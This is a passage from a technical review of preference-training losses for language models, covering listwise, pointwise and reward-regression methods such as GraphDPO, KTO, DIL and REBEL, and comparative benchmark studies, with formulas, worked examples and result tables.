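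Qu and colleagues argue that weights that are bounded and sum to zero reduce variance. But GRPO's advantages also sum to zero within each group, and with rewards of 0 and 1, the first steps of the two methods point in the same direction for any one prompt and differ only in length. They also prove that a version with the KL divergence reversed gives exactly the ordinary policy gradient on the first step. Any reduction in variance must therefore come from the weighting of prompts or from later updates on the same batch. Qu and colleagues report better accuracy than policy-gradient methods in logic, mathematics, programming and geometry, using models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

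### Ties and partial orders

Automatic checks often give many responses the same score. If three of eight answers to a math problem are right, 15 of the 28 pairs contain one right and one wrong answer. The other 13 pairs are tied, so a strict ranking has to order them arbitrarily.

GraphDPO, which Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Beyond Pairs*, makes only the comparisons that the scores support. It groups responses with equal scores and has each response compete against all those in lower groups:

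loss for response i = −v_i + log(exp(v_i) + Σ exp(v_j) over lower-scoring j).

It then averages over the responses that have at least one other response ranked below them. The loss never compares responses in the same group. When there are only two responses and their scores differ, it is the ordinary DPO loss.

Liu and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on eight fresh samples per prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over seeds. MATH-500 is a harder mathematics test than GSM8K, and APPS is a programming test.

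| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 87.1 ± 0.8 | 82.7 ± 0.4 | 68.4 ± 1.1 |
| GRPO | 85.6 ± 0.3 | 84.0 ± 0.3 | 68.7 ± 1.2 |
| Plackett-Luce | 88.8 ± 0.2 | 82.3 ± 1.8 | 68.8 ± 0.4 |
| LiPO | 89.7 ± 0.6 | 85.4 ± 0.3 | 69.0 ± 0.5 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 ± 0.3 | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 72.9 ± 0.7 |

Much of GraphDPO's lead over Plackett-Luce probably comes from not imposing an order on tied responses. With two responses per prompt, the two losses differ only when the responses tie, yet GraphDPO scored 88.8% on GSM8K and Plackett-Luce scored 86.7%. GraphDPO's accuracy rose to 92.0% with four responses and 92.4% with eight, so most of the gain from longer lists came from going from two responses to four.

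GraphDPO with two responses is essentially DPO with a KL penalty, yet it outscored the DPO baseline that used the best and worst of eight responses, which suggests caution about differences of a point or two. Liu and colleagues did not report gradient variance. The closest measure of stability in these experiments is the spread over seeds, which shows no consistent pattern. Plackett-Luce had the smallest spread on GSM8K and the largest on MATH-500.

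On APPS, GraphDPO ranks programs by the fraction of tests they pass, so it can rank one program above another even when each passes a test the other fails. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi et al., 2026) ranks one response above another only if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. Its method, POLPO, maximises the total Plackett-Luce probability of all rankings consistent with these comparisons.

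For example, suppose program A passes tests 1 and 2, B passes only test 3, and C passes only test 1. A beats C, but B is comparable with neither. Three complete rankings put A above C, and their probabilities add up to exp(v_A)/(exp(v_A) + exp(v_C)). B's score does not appear in this sum, so training neither rewards nor penalises B.

Yamashita and colleagues tested this on a small program-writing task with 60 checks, where they could calculate the exact probability of a fully correct program. In three versions of the task, POLPO raised this probability to 0.9 after about 100,000 sampled programs, in all five seeds. GRPO never reached 0.9 within 512,000 samples when it was rewarded only for programs that passed every check. When the reward was the pass rate, it reached 0.9 in seven of 15 runs. In one version, GRPO passed 98% of checks on average but had only a 0.03% chance of passing one check,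 which POLPO passed 99% of the time.

A variant that kept POLPO's loss but ranked by pass rate needed more samples than POLPO in two versions, and in the third it failed in two of five seeds. The choice of comparisons therefore mattered as well as the listwise loss. The experiment measures how many samples training needs, not gradient noise.

POLPO's strictness could be a problem when there are many unrelated checks. If two responses each had an independent 50% chance of passing each of ten checks, one would dominate the other in only 11% of pairs. Real checks are usually correlated, which makes dominance more common.

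### Sets of good answers

In recommendation, the data often consist of a set of items a person liked and a set of other items, with no order inside either. The exact Plackett-Luce probability that all k liked items outrank the rest is a sum over k! orders, or 2^k terms after rearrangement. Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, replace it with the probability that k independent draws from the list would produce each liked item exactly once. The loss, apart from a constant, is

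−Σ v_i over liked items + k · log(Σ exp(v_j) over all items).

The replacement loss is never lower than the exact loss. With two liked items, two others and equal rewards, the exact probability is 1/6 and the replacement is 1/8, so the losses are 1.79 and 2.08. The gap can grow as the liked items pull ahead, because the replacement also pushes them toward equal probability. If one of the k liked items holds more than 1/k of the total weight, the replacement lowers that item's reward, even though the data doesn't show that it is worse than the other liked items. GraphDPO's loss doesn't do this, because it compares each good response only with worse ones.

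On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Mult-DPO's top five recommendations on Reddit conversations had an NDCG of 0.137 (a perfect list scores 1), compared with 0.115 for the pairwise loss on all pairs and 0.092 for ordinary DPO. On Goodreads, Mult-DPO scored 0.129 and the all-pairs loss scored 0.125, a difference about the size of the standard error. Scoring extra candidates takes little compute here because film and book titles are short compared with the prompt, which is rarely true of a chatbot's answers.

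### When the ranking is wrong

Wu and colleagues protect the Plackett-Luce loss against bad rankings by mixing in the worst possible one:

(1 − ρ) · loss on the given ranking + ρ · loss on the worst ranking.

The worst ranking is provably the model's current order reversed, so finding it takes one sort instead of a search through all K! orders. For a pair that the model ranks correctly, the loss is equivalent to label smoothing. At ρ = 0.05, the reward gap that minimizes the loss is log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9, so the loss keeps rewards from growing without limit.

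They trained Qwen3-8B on UltraFeedback's lists of four responses, with some of the rankings corrupted, and tested it on uncorrupted rankings. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement between rankings and 0 for none.

| Training rankings | DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in every list | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
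| Wrong response promoted to first in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Wrong response promoted to first in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

Swapping near-tied responses did modest harm even when done in every list, but promoting a bad response to first place ruined training. The robust loss helped somewhat at ρ = 0.05, but at 0.10 it was worse than the ordinary Plackett-Luce loss in every row. On a 0.6-billion-parameter model, Plackett-Luce did no better than DPO with clean data (0.288 against 0.298).

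In a second experiment, a reward model ranked fresh responses from the policy. Without the robust term, ranking four responses instead of two made no consistent difference. For the 8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's chosen answer 25.0% of the time with two responses and 23.8% with four. Adding the robust term with ρ = 0.05 raised these win rates to 27.7% and 28.9%. The gain was larger with four responses, but four still beat two by only 1.2 points. The convergence proofs assume a limit on gradient variance, and the experiments measure rankings, rewards and win rates rather than gradient variance itself.

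### What longer lists cost

Lists of four need twice as many responses per prompt as pairs, and training has to process all of them. Memory use doesn't have to double, because one can first compute the log-probabilities without storing the intermediate results, use them to calculate each response's weight, and then backpropagate through the responses one at a time. This gives the same gradient but requires an extra forward pass.

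As lists get longer, the work of labelling responses can grow faster than the work of generating them. Liu and colleagues note that the number of labels in LiPO-λ rises with the square of the list length, so eight responses need 28 comparisons. A judge that ranks the whole list in one call avoids this growth but may be less reliable on long lists.

Sampling several responses to the same prompt can also be impractical, for example when an agent acts on a live system that can't be reset. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) instead draws small batches from a store of past attempts, ranks each batch by reward and trains on the winners. Its results varied less between random seeds than those of REINFORCE++, a policy-gradient method that also doesn't need several responses per prompt.

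Judges may put effort into finding the best answer but little into ordering the poor ones, which would make the lower ranks less reliable. Yet the Plackett-Luce loss gives its largest weight, −1.08 in the example, to the response in last place. If that response is also very unlikely under the policy, lowering its probability is riskier because of the squeezing effect. Stopping after the first choice avoids the problem, since the loss then depends only on which of the four responses is ranked best. This keeps 0.75 of the 1.92 units of information, as much as 1.5 comparisons provide.

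Most of these lists depend on a judge model, and adding responses to a list doesn't correct the judge's systematic errors. In Katkuri and colleagues' preliminary trials, an open 8-billion-parameter judge produced no successful robot policy. Before collecting longer lists, one can freeze the policy and compare the gradient noise scale for lists and pairs with the same total number of responses.

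## Training on reward values or separate labels for each response

Pairwise and listwise losses depend only on differences between responses, so training can make all the compared responses less likely without raising the loss. Two groups of methods use more than the order of the responses. The first gives each response its own target, so its absolute probability affects the loss. The second fits the policy to the size of the gap between two rewards. This still doesn't fix the absolute probabilities, but it lets training treat a near-tie differently from a clear win.

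### One label for each response

KTO needs only a label of desirable or undesirable for each response, so the data don't have to come in pairs. Let a be the change in a response's log-probability relative to the reference policy. The loss is

λ_D · [1 − σ(β(a − z_0))] for a desirable response, and

λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z_0 − a))] for an undesirable one.

The reference point z_0 is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy. Estimating it properly would take new samples at every step. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in the batch with a response to another prompt, average a over these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. This estimate is biased but requires only one extra forward pass. Training treats z_0 as a constant, so it changes the size of each response's gradient but not its direction. Removing z_0 lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 53.5%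 to 49.5%.

DPO's loss is the same for both cases in the earlier example, where the log-probabilities changed by +5 and −5 in the first case and by −5 and −15 in the second. With β = 0.1, z_0 = 0 and both λ at 1, KTO's total loss is only slightly lower in the first case (0.76) than in the second (0.80).

The original KTO experiments, from 2024, used Pythia and Llama models of 1 to 30 billion parameters and split each comparison into one desirable and one undesirable response. Without prior supervised fine-tuning, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but it did not beat DPO on the Pythia models. On a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, KTO scored 53.5% on GSM8K and DPO scored 40.0%. KTO scored 50.0% when trained on only one response per prompt.

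The separate labels may explain little of this gain. When Ethayarajh and colleagues kept the labels but replaced σ with log σ, as in DPO, the score fell to 42.5%. On this test, the gain seems to come more from the low weight that the original loss gives to responses the model gets badly wrong.

### Learning a ratio of probabilities

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, train the policy to imitate the chosen responses. If it does so perfectly, π_θ/π_ref equals π_chosen/π_ref, which a classifier can estimate. When the classifier sees equal numbers of chosen responses and samples from the reference policy, its ideal log-odds that a response is a chosen one are log(π_chosen/π_ref). Their method, DIL, uses log(π_θ/π_ref) as the classifier's log-odds, so training the classifier trains the policy. DIL has three versions, which measure errors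 in the ratio differently.

The table also includes DDRO, which Higuchi and Suzuki (2025) derive in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* from the ratio between undesirable and desirable responses. The DDRO row assumes that half the reference policy's responses are desirable. The last column gives the weights on the chosen and rejected gradients once each response's log-probability has fallen by 3.

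| Loss | Formula | Weight on chosen | Weight on rejected | Weights at a_w = a_l = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIL-BCE | −log σ(a_w) − log σ(−a_l) | σ(−a_w) | σ(a_l) | 0.95 and 0.05 |
| DIL-UKL | −a_w + exp(a_l) | 1 | exp(a_l) | 1 and 0.05 |
| DIL-LSIF | −exp(a_w) + ½ exp(2a_l) | exp(a_w) | exp(2a_l) | 0.05 and 0.002 |
| DDRO | −a_w − log(2 − exp(a_l)) | 1 | exp(a_l)/(2 − exp(a_l)) | 1 and 0.03 |

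Each formula is a function of a_w plus a function of a_l. Differentiating with respect to the chosen log-probability removes the a_l term, so the chosen response's weight does not depend on the rejected response, whereas in DPO both weights depend on a_w − a_l. The level also matters much more here than in KTO. DIL-BCE's loss is 0.01 in the first case above and 5.01 in the second.

A drawback of DIL-LSIF, the default in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, is that its push on a chosen response weakens as that response loses probability and strengthens as it gains probability, reaching 148 times its starting value if the log-probability rises by 5.

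DIL also uses rejected responses in place of samples from the reference policy. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026), which extends DIL to agents, does the same. But rejected responses are worse than typical ones, so this changes the target. Suppose the reference policy wrote both responses in every pair, and let W be a response's average win rate. The intended ratio, π_chosen/π_ref, is 2W, but the classifier learns π_chosen/π_rejected, which is W/(1 − W). For three equally likely responses with win rates of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the intended ratios are 1.6, 1 and 0.4, which average 1, as they must for the policy's probabilities to sum to 1. The learned ratios are 4, 1 and 0.25, which average 1.75, so no policy can match them all.

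*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) avoids this problem by using both responses as the background sample. It also accepts numerical rewards. Each of K responses counts as a good example in proportion to exp(reward/α), where α is a temperature, and as a background example with weight 1/K. For a pair with a clear winner, the loss becomes

−log σ(βa_w) − ½ log σ(−βa_w) − ½ log σ(−βa_l).

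Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, derive the same formula from an estimate of mutual information and call it mutual information optimisation (MIO). The weight on the chosen response is β(1 − 1.5σ(βa_w)), which turns negative once βa_w passes log 2. With β = 1, training stops raising a chosen response's probability once it has doubled. Doubling is the correct ratio, 2W, for a response that always wins.

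DDRO doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. Higuchi and Suzuki prove that with enough data the policy converges to the distribution of desirable responses, which is a modest goal. If the reference policy writes two responses equally often, and judges approve of one 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, the ideal DDRO policy still writes the worse one 10% of the time. The proof also assumes that the share of desirable responses is the same for every prompt, which is unlikely when some prompts are harder than others.

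DDRO's formula also has a practical weakness, because its loss becomes infinite when a rejected response doubles in probability. Doubling adds only 0.69 to the response's log-probability, which may be a sum over hundreds of tokens. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) reports that DDRO's ratio often diverges and destabilises training. It proposes comparing desirable responses with a mixture of desirable and undesirable ones, which keeps the ratio bounded.

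### Separate weights, shared parameters

At the start of training, a_w and a_l are both zero, and all these losses give the two responses equal weights (if λ_D = λ_U in KTO). The first step on a pair therefore points in the same direction as DPO's. The log-probabilities of the two responses still depend on the same parameters, so the change in the chosen log-probability includes −d_l(s_w·s_l) and can be negative.

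In the two-parameter example, with s_w = (1, 0) and s_l = (1.5, 1), DPO's ratio d_w/d_l stays at 1, so the chosen response keeps losing probability. Under DIL-BCE, if the gradients stayed fixed, the chosen log-probability would fall by only about 0.11 and the rejected one by about 0.6 before the ratio reached 1.5, the lower edge of the disentanglement band. The chosen log-probability would then start to rise.

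The improvement is similar but less complete in real training runs. When Xiao and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, the likelihood of the chosen responses still fell with DIL, but less than with DPO or SimPO. Lv and colleagues report that with MIO, the implicit reward rose for chosen responses and fell slightly for rejected ones.

Lv and colleagues also argue that MIO has less gradient variance than DPO, because DPO corresponds to a noisier estimator of mutual information. They measured the two estimators' gradient variance with a small network on pairs of correlated random numbers, and the variance was much lower for MIO's estimator. This doesn't show that the same holds for a language model. They also argue that MIO's push on a rejected response grows without limit as its probability approaches zero. Like the claims about DPO's gradient imbalance, this is true only of the derivative with respect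 to the probability itself. The weight on the log-probability gradient, ½βσ(βa_l), shrinks towards zero.

### How the separate losses performed

Three of these papers trained versions of Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and tested them on GSM8K.

| Experiment | Before preference training | DPO | KTO | DIL | MIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | – | – |
| Xiao and colleagues | 28.1 | 21.8 | 36.6 | 32.2 | – |
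| Lv and colleagues | 32.3 | 36.5 | 41.8 | 28.4 | 40.2 |

KTO scored higher than DPO in both papers. DIL scored ten points higher than DPO in its own paper but eight points lower in the other. The ranking also changes with the model. On Llama 3 8B, Xiao and colleagues report 49.0 for DIL, 39.0 for KTO and 38.7 for DPO.

MIO came first on five of Lv and colleagues' eight tests, but by only 0.03 points on two of those five. Noise-contrastive alignment has the same loss formula for pairs, yet it scored 37.7 on GSM8K, 2.5 points below MIO, and 18.5 on the algebra test AQuA-RAT, 6.3 points below. Differences in settings, or chance, can apparently affect scores as much as many of the differences between losses.

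Separate labels also work for diffusion language models, whose log-probabilities are noisy estimates. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* combines KTO with those estimates in ELBO-KTO, which borrows VRPO's noise-reduction techniques. ELBO-KTO processes only one response per example, which roughly halves the memory for activations. An AI judge preferred the trained LLaDA model to the original in 65.9% of comparisons on one dataset and 62.3% on UltraFeedback. GSM8K accuracy rose from 79.5% to 82.8%.

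ELBO-KTO uses the batch's average a as the baseline in place of z_0, which takes no extra computation. In three combinations of β and learning rate, this raised the win rate by 5.3 to 9.3 points over having no baseline. The paper proves that, among baselines shared by the whole batch, this one minimises the sampling noise in the centred values, but it did not measure gradient variance in training. If every response in the batch loses the same amount of log-probability, the average falls with them and the loss doesn't change, so this baseline gives up part of the benefit of separate targets.

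### Fitting the size of the reward gap

When a reward model has scored the responses, the policy could in principle fit those scores directly. Doing so would require the costly sum Z(x), so Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, fit the difference between two rewards, where Z(x) cancels as in DPO. They minimise

[β(a_1 − a_2) − (r_1 − r_2)]².

In each round of REBEL, the current policy generates new pairs, and a_1 and a_2 measure changes since the round began. The loss resembles IPO's, but each pair has its own target instead of a fixed margin.

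Suppose the reward model scores the better response 0.1 higher in one pair and 3 higher in another. The pairwise loss uses only the label "better", so it treats the two pairs alike. The table gives the loss and, in brackets, how fast it falls as the implicit reward gap grows.

| Implicit reward gap | Pairwise loss, either pair | Regression, true gap 0.1 | Regression, true gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
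| 0 | 0.69 (+0.50) | 0.01 (+0.2) | 9.00 (+6.0) |
| 0.1 | 0.64 (+0.48) | 0 (0) | 8.41 (+5.8) |
| 3 | 0.05 (+0.05) | 8.41 (−5.8) | 0 (0) |

At the start, regression pushes the second pair 30 times as hard as the first. Regression stops when each gap reaches its target, whereas the pairwise loss keeps widening both gaps. Regression is also less sensitive to errors on near-ties. If each reward has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the label on the first pair is wrong 24% of the time, and a wrong label reverses the pairwise loss's push of 0.5. The same error shifts the regression target by about 0.14.

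This advantage is relative to pairwise training with one label per pair. If each pair had enough labels from judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model, the pairwise loss would have its minimum at the same gaps of 0.1 and 3.

Regression does not determine the level either, and each step still moves along s_1 − s_2, so gradient entanglement remains. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect fit leaves an unknown constant for each prompt. Only the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 determines this constant, and training on a few sampled pairs can't enforce that requirement.

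For each pair, the first gradient step has the same direction as P3O's, and the second response's reward acts as a baseline for the first response's. Gao and colleagues say this reduces variance, but they did not measure variance in their experiments.

Their most informative test changed only the loss. On TL;DR summaries, REBEL and an iterative version of DPO both trained on fresh pairs with the same reward model, but DPO used only the sign of each reward gap. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones, and the table shows average win rates over three seeds.

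| Model | Iterative DPO | PPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 47.2% | 51.7% | 55.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 63.1% | 67.4% | 70.2% |

Standard deviations across seeds were about 1.4 points, so training on the size of the reward gap clearly helped, although REBEL also moved slightly further from the starting model. The benefit was smaller with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where both methods used the best and worst of the same five responses to each prompt. REBEL's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 48.3%, against 44.9% for DPO, but the ordinary win rates (41.8% and 41.6%) and Arena-Hard scores (34.5 and 34.0) were nearly equal. The exact gap may have added less because choosing the best and worst responses removes most near-ties. A second round of REBEL raised the length-controlled win rate to 50.0% but lowered the Arena-Hard score to 30.4.

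*Reward distillation* applies the same squared loss to a fixed dataset. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) trains the policy's implicit reward gaps to match those of a reward model, and uses several reward models to guard against the errors of any one. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) combines distillation with learning directly from preferences.

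### Pairs that the judge scores equally

A binary preference can't record a tie. *DPL* (Nath, Volozin et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4 gave the two responses about the same score in roughly 17% of UltraFeedback pairs, but DPO still has to treat one of them as better. Reward distillation would set the target reward gap to zero, but that doesn't distinguish two excellent responses from two terrible ones.

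DPL addresses this without distilling rewards. It combines one term that raises the chosen response's likelihood, one that compares the two responses, and one that lowers the rejected response's likelihood. The responses' scores, from 1 to 10, determine which terms apply. If one response scores at least 7 and the other below 4, all three terms have full weight. If the two tie at 7 or above, DPL only raises the chosen response's likelihood, and if they tie below 4, it only lowers the rejected response's likelihood.

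The third term is −log(1 − π_θ(y_l|x)), which weights the gradient of the rejected response's log-probability by π_l/(1 − π_l). If the whole response has a log-probability of −50, the weight is about 2 × 10⁻²², so the term has almost no effect unless the code averages log-probabilities over tokens.

Nath and colleagues trained Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and had GPT-4o rate six models' answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. The better version of DPL gave the top-rated answer 21.3% of the time, compared with 17.1% for KTO. The tied pairs contributed little to that version's performance. A reward model scored its responses above KTO's 60.5% of the time when training included the tied pairs and 59.9% when it didn't. Removing them had a larger effect on the other version, which averages log-probabilities over tokens, lowering its rate from 58.8% to 56.5%.

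### What these methods need in return

REBEL and reward distillation need reward gaps of the right size. Doubling every reward doubles the target margins, which has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. One response with a very low score can also dominate a batch, because the weight on a pair's gradient grows in proportion to the reward gap, whereas the pairwise loss limits that weight.

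KTO needs a suitable balance between labels, so Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting λ_D and λ_U to make the total weight of desirable examples 1 to 1.5 times that of undesirable ones. When they discarded 90% of the desirable examples and raised λ_D to 13.33, a 7-billion-parameter Llama trained with KTO still did better than one trained with DPO. But reweighting can't replace the variety of the discarded examples. In the diffusion experiments, which also rebalanced the classes, removing desirable examples hurt much more than removing undesirable ones.

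Separate labels also depend on judges using the same standard. Suppose two responses deserve 7.5 and 6.5 out of 10, a response needs 7 to count as desirable, and judges differ in strictness with a standard deviation of 1. Every judge ranks the pair correctly, but only 38% give the two responses different labels. Another 31% call both desirable, and 31% call both undesirable. KTO would then push both responses in the same direction for most judges. Regression on the gap avoids this problem because taking the difference between one judge's two scores removes that judge's strictness. But it doesn't remove errors that differ between scores, and the variances of two such errors add.

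The experiments with KTO hardly test this drawback, because they mostly split existing comparisons, labelling every chosen response desirable and every rejected one undesirable. The labels therefore kept the consistency of side-by-side judgement. Even the "unpaired" dataset on which ELBO-KTO reached 65.9% was converted from pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better when preferences are consistent and contain little noise, and KTO when they conflict. If judges compare responses reliably but grade them inconsistently, collecting comparisons and then splitting them may be safer than asking for separate grades, although a split label shows only that a response was preferred to its partner, not that it was good.

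## Deciding between the methods: the comparative evidence

Most results so far come from papers that proposed one of the methods tested, and these results depend on how carefully the researchers tuned the competing methods. Studies in which researchers tune every loss are rarer but more useful.

### Pairwise against pointwise losses

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) compared eight losses on fixed sets of comparisons. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO depend on the difference between the two responses' scores. ORPO's score is the log of the odds π/(1 − π). Noise-contrastive alignment (NCA), APO-Zero, ASFT and Cal-DPO have separate terms for each response. ASFT uses the same odds as ORPO, and Cal-DPO also has a pairwise term.

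They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary conversations, then trained it on UltraFeedback with each loss. For most losses they tried at least six values of β and three or four learning rates. They repeated this with Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, and trained two Qwen2.5 models on about 53,000 pairs of mathematics solutions. The table gives each loss's result at its best settings. The mathematics scores are accuracies averaged over six tests.

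| Loss | Type | Llama 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 7B, mathematics | Qwen 14B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
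| ASFT | Pointwise | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

On Llama 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 14B, all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones. A random ranking would produce this result on any one model with probability 1/70. Results on Llama 3B were mixed. When that model learned to summarise Reddit posts, seven of the eight losses won 90–93% of comparisons with the reference summaries, and the pointwise APO-Zero came first.

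The pairwise and pointwise losses differ in other ways too, so the best evidence comes from using the same score in both forms. With the score from AlphaPO, a variant of SimPO, the pairwise form reached 31.6 on Qwen 14B and the pointwise form reached 29.2. On Qwen 7B, the difference was only 0.2 points.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses leave a model less capacity for difficult pairs, because the model must also move each prompt's average score towards its targets, which a pairwise loss can ignore. If this is right, the control over absolute probabilities that makes pointwise losses attractive also has a drawback. The researchers expect this to matter only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, but they judge difficulty partly by where the performance gap between the methods appeared, so the explanation needs a test on new tasks.

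The size of the gap is also uncertain because several of the best settings were at the edge of the range searched. On Llama 8B, three pointwise losses did best at the lowest learning rate tried, while DPO and IPO did best at the highest.

Tuning often mattered more than the choice of loss. ASFT originally had no β parameter, and adding one raised its win rate on summaries by 43.4 points. ORPO originally combined supervised and preference training in one stage, and separating them raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%.

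### Twenty versions of DPO

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DPO and 19 other preference losses, using five seeds per loss, and tested it on GSM8K. After correction for multiple tests, no loss was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that developers can safely use ordinary DPO.

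The experiment was too small to show that the losses are equivalent. DPO averaged 49.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so another loss with the same spread would have needed a lead of about six points to pass the test. ORPO's lead was 4.1 points and DPO-Positive's was 3.9. Each of the six highest-scoring losses either supports the chosen response directly or limits the margin, which fits the earlier evidence that such corrections help in mathematics.

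The training code also never passed the seed to the routine that orders the data, and 12 of the 20 losses finished with identical values in all five runs. It is hard to see how identical runs could produce the different accuracies that the paper reports. Li fixed the fault and retrained five methods with three seeds each. Supervised training on correct solutions reached 54.4%, ahead of the preference losses IPO (52.2%), KTO (51.2%), DPO (49.1%) and SimPO (38.7%).

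SimPO's low score may partly reflect its settings. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, a γ/β ratio of 5, so the chosen response must be 148 times as likely per token as the rejected one to reach the target margin. The best ratios that Gorbatovski and colleagues report are between 0.05 and 0.8. But the settings can't be the whole explanation, because SimPO came first with Li's settings at 7 billion parameters, scoring 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for supervised training.

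That reversal mostly reflects formatting, since the scores count only answers in the required format. With more flexible marking, SimPO's score falls by 4.9 points to about 80.9%, and supervised training's rises by 3.9 points to about 80.3%. On a harder mathematics test, the 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored within 0.54 points of each other.

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more methods across different tasks, rewards and settings. Li counts 17 algorithms and 3,500 runs in the study, but notes that it used a single model size and so could not show whether rankings change with scale.

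### Fixed pairs against fresh samples

Most comparisons from 2024 tested DPO on fixed data against PPO, and they often favoured PPO. Newer experiments help separate the effect of the loss from the effect of sampling new responses during training.

In Li's experiments at 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO reached 58.0% on GSM8K, 8.9 points above DPO, but took about six times as long as supervised training. The two methods differed in both their loss and their data, since only GRPO learned from fresh samples. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that DPO and GRPO performed about equally well when both trained on fresh samples, and that both did much better than DPO on fixed data. DPO came close to the fully online versions even when it refreshed its samples less often. These results suggest that most of GRPO's advantage comes from fresh samples,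 and that developers can get that advantage with a pairwise loss.

Online training can also perform worse than its objective would suggest. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia-2.8B with PPO against a learned reward model, then replaced the reward model with the same judge that measured the final win rate. The win rate fell in all eight combinations of dataset and β, in one case from 70.5% to 42.0%, although the change should have raised it. One possible reason is that the judge gave a noisier signal, because it scored each response against a single random response from the original model, whereas the reward model scored each response alone. Across all the objectives they tried, the training loss predicted the win rate better than β or the accuracy of the preference model did. They recommend running several seeds, because the optimiser may fail to reach a good solution even when the objective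 is good.

### Methods that differ only in form

Some named methods differ less than they seem to. Gaikwad rewrites 33 methods in a standard form and treats two as equivalent if they rank responses in the same order at the optimum.

| Group | Methods |
|---|---|
| Same form as DPO | SPPO, Nash-MD, INPO, DNO, APO, RSO, XPO, cDPO, rDPO |
| Same form as each other | SimPO and ORPO |
| Same form as each other | IPO and IPO-MD |
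| No equivalent pairwise form | KTO, BCO, WPO, GRPO, leave-one-out |
| Outside the analysis | PPO, ReMax, RTO |

The first group includes methods derived from game theory (such as SPPO and Nash-MD) and methods that allow for wrong labels (cDPO and rDPO). The novelty of a method's derivation is therefore not a reason to expect different results from it.

As Gaikwad acknowledges, though, we can learn little about training from the classification, because equivalent methods can have different gradients. SimPO and ORPO have the same form, yet in Li's comparison of 20 losses, SimPO came last and ORPO came first, 15.7 points ahead. It is also doubtful that SPPO belongs in the first group, because its usual loss gives each response its own target.

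DPO and RLHF can have different optima, even though the original derivation gives them the same one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that when an implicit assumption of that derivation fails, slightly widening the margin of RLHF's optimal policy can lower the DPO loss.

### Whether pairwise training varies less

One recent result favours pairwise training on stability. In *Pairwise Ranking Outperforms Single-Action RL for Offline Explanation Selection*, Chowdhury and Shahrokh Esfahani (2026) trained small networks to choose the best of 40 prewritten explanations for a recommendation. They scored each choice by BERTScore F1, which measures similarity to a reference text. Over five seeds, DPO had a standard deviation of 0.0006, the lowest of the reinforcement-learning methods they tried, and an average of 0.475, against 0.470 for GRPO and 0.458 for PPO. LambdaRank, a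 pairwise ranking method that uses the scores of all 40 candidates, averaged 0.500.

This setting avoids most of the problems that make preference training of language models unstable. The network has about a million parameters and makes one choice, so there are no long responses with shared text. The labels come from a formula, so they contain no disagreement between judges. DPO used up to 80 pairs per example, while PPO and GRPO updated on one sampled choice, so DPO's lower spread may come from using more labels. On a second dataset with 18 candidates, DPO's standard deviation was 0.002, the same as GRPO's.

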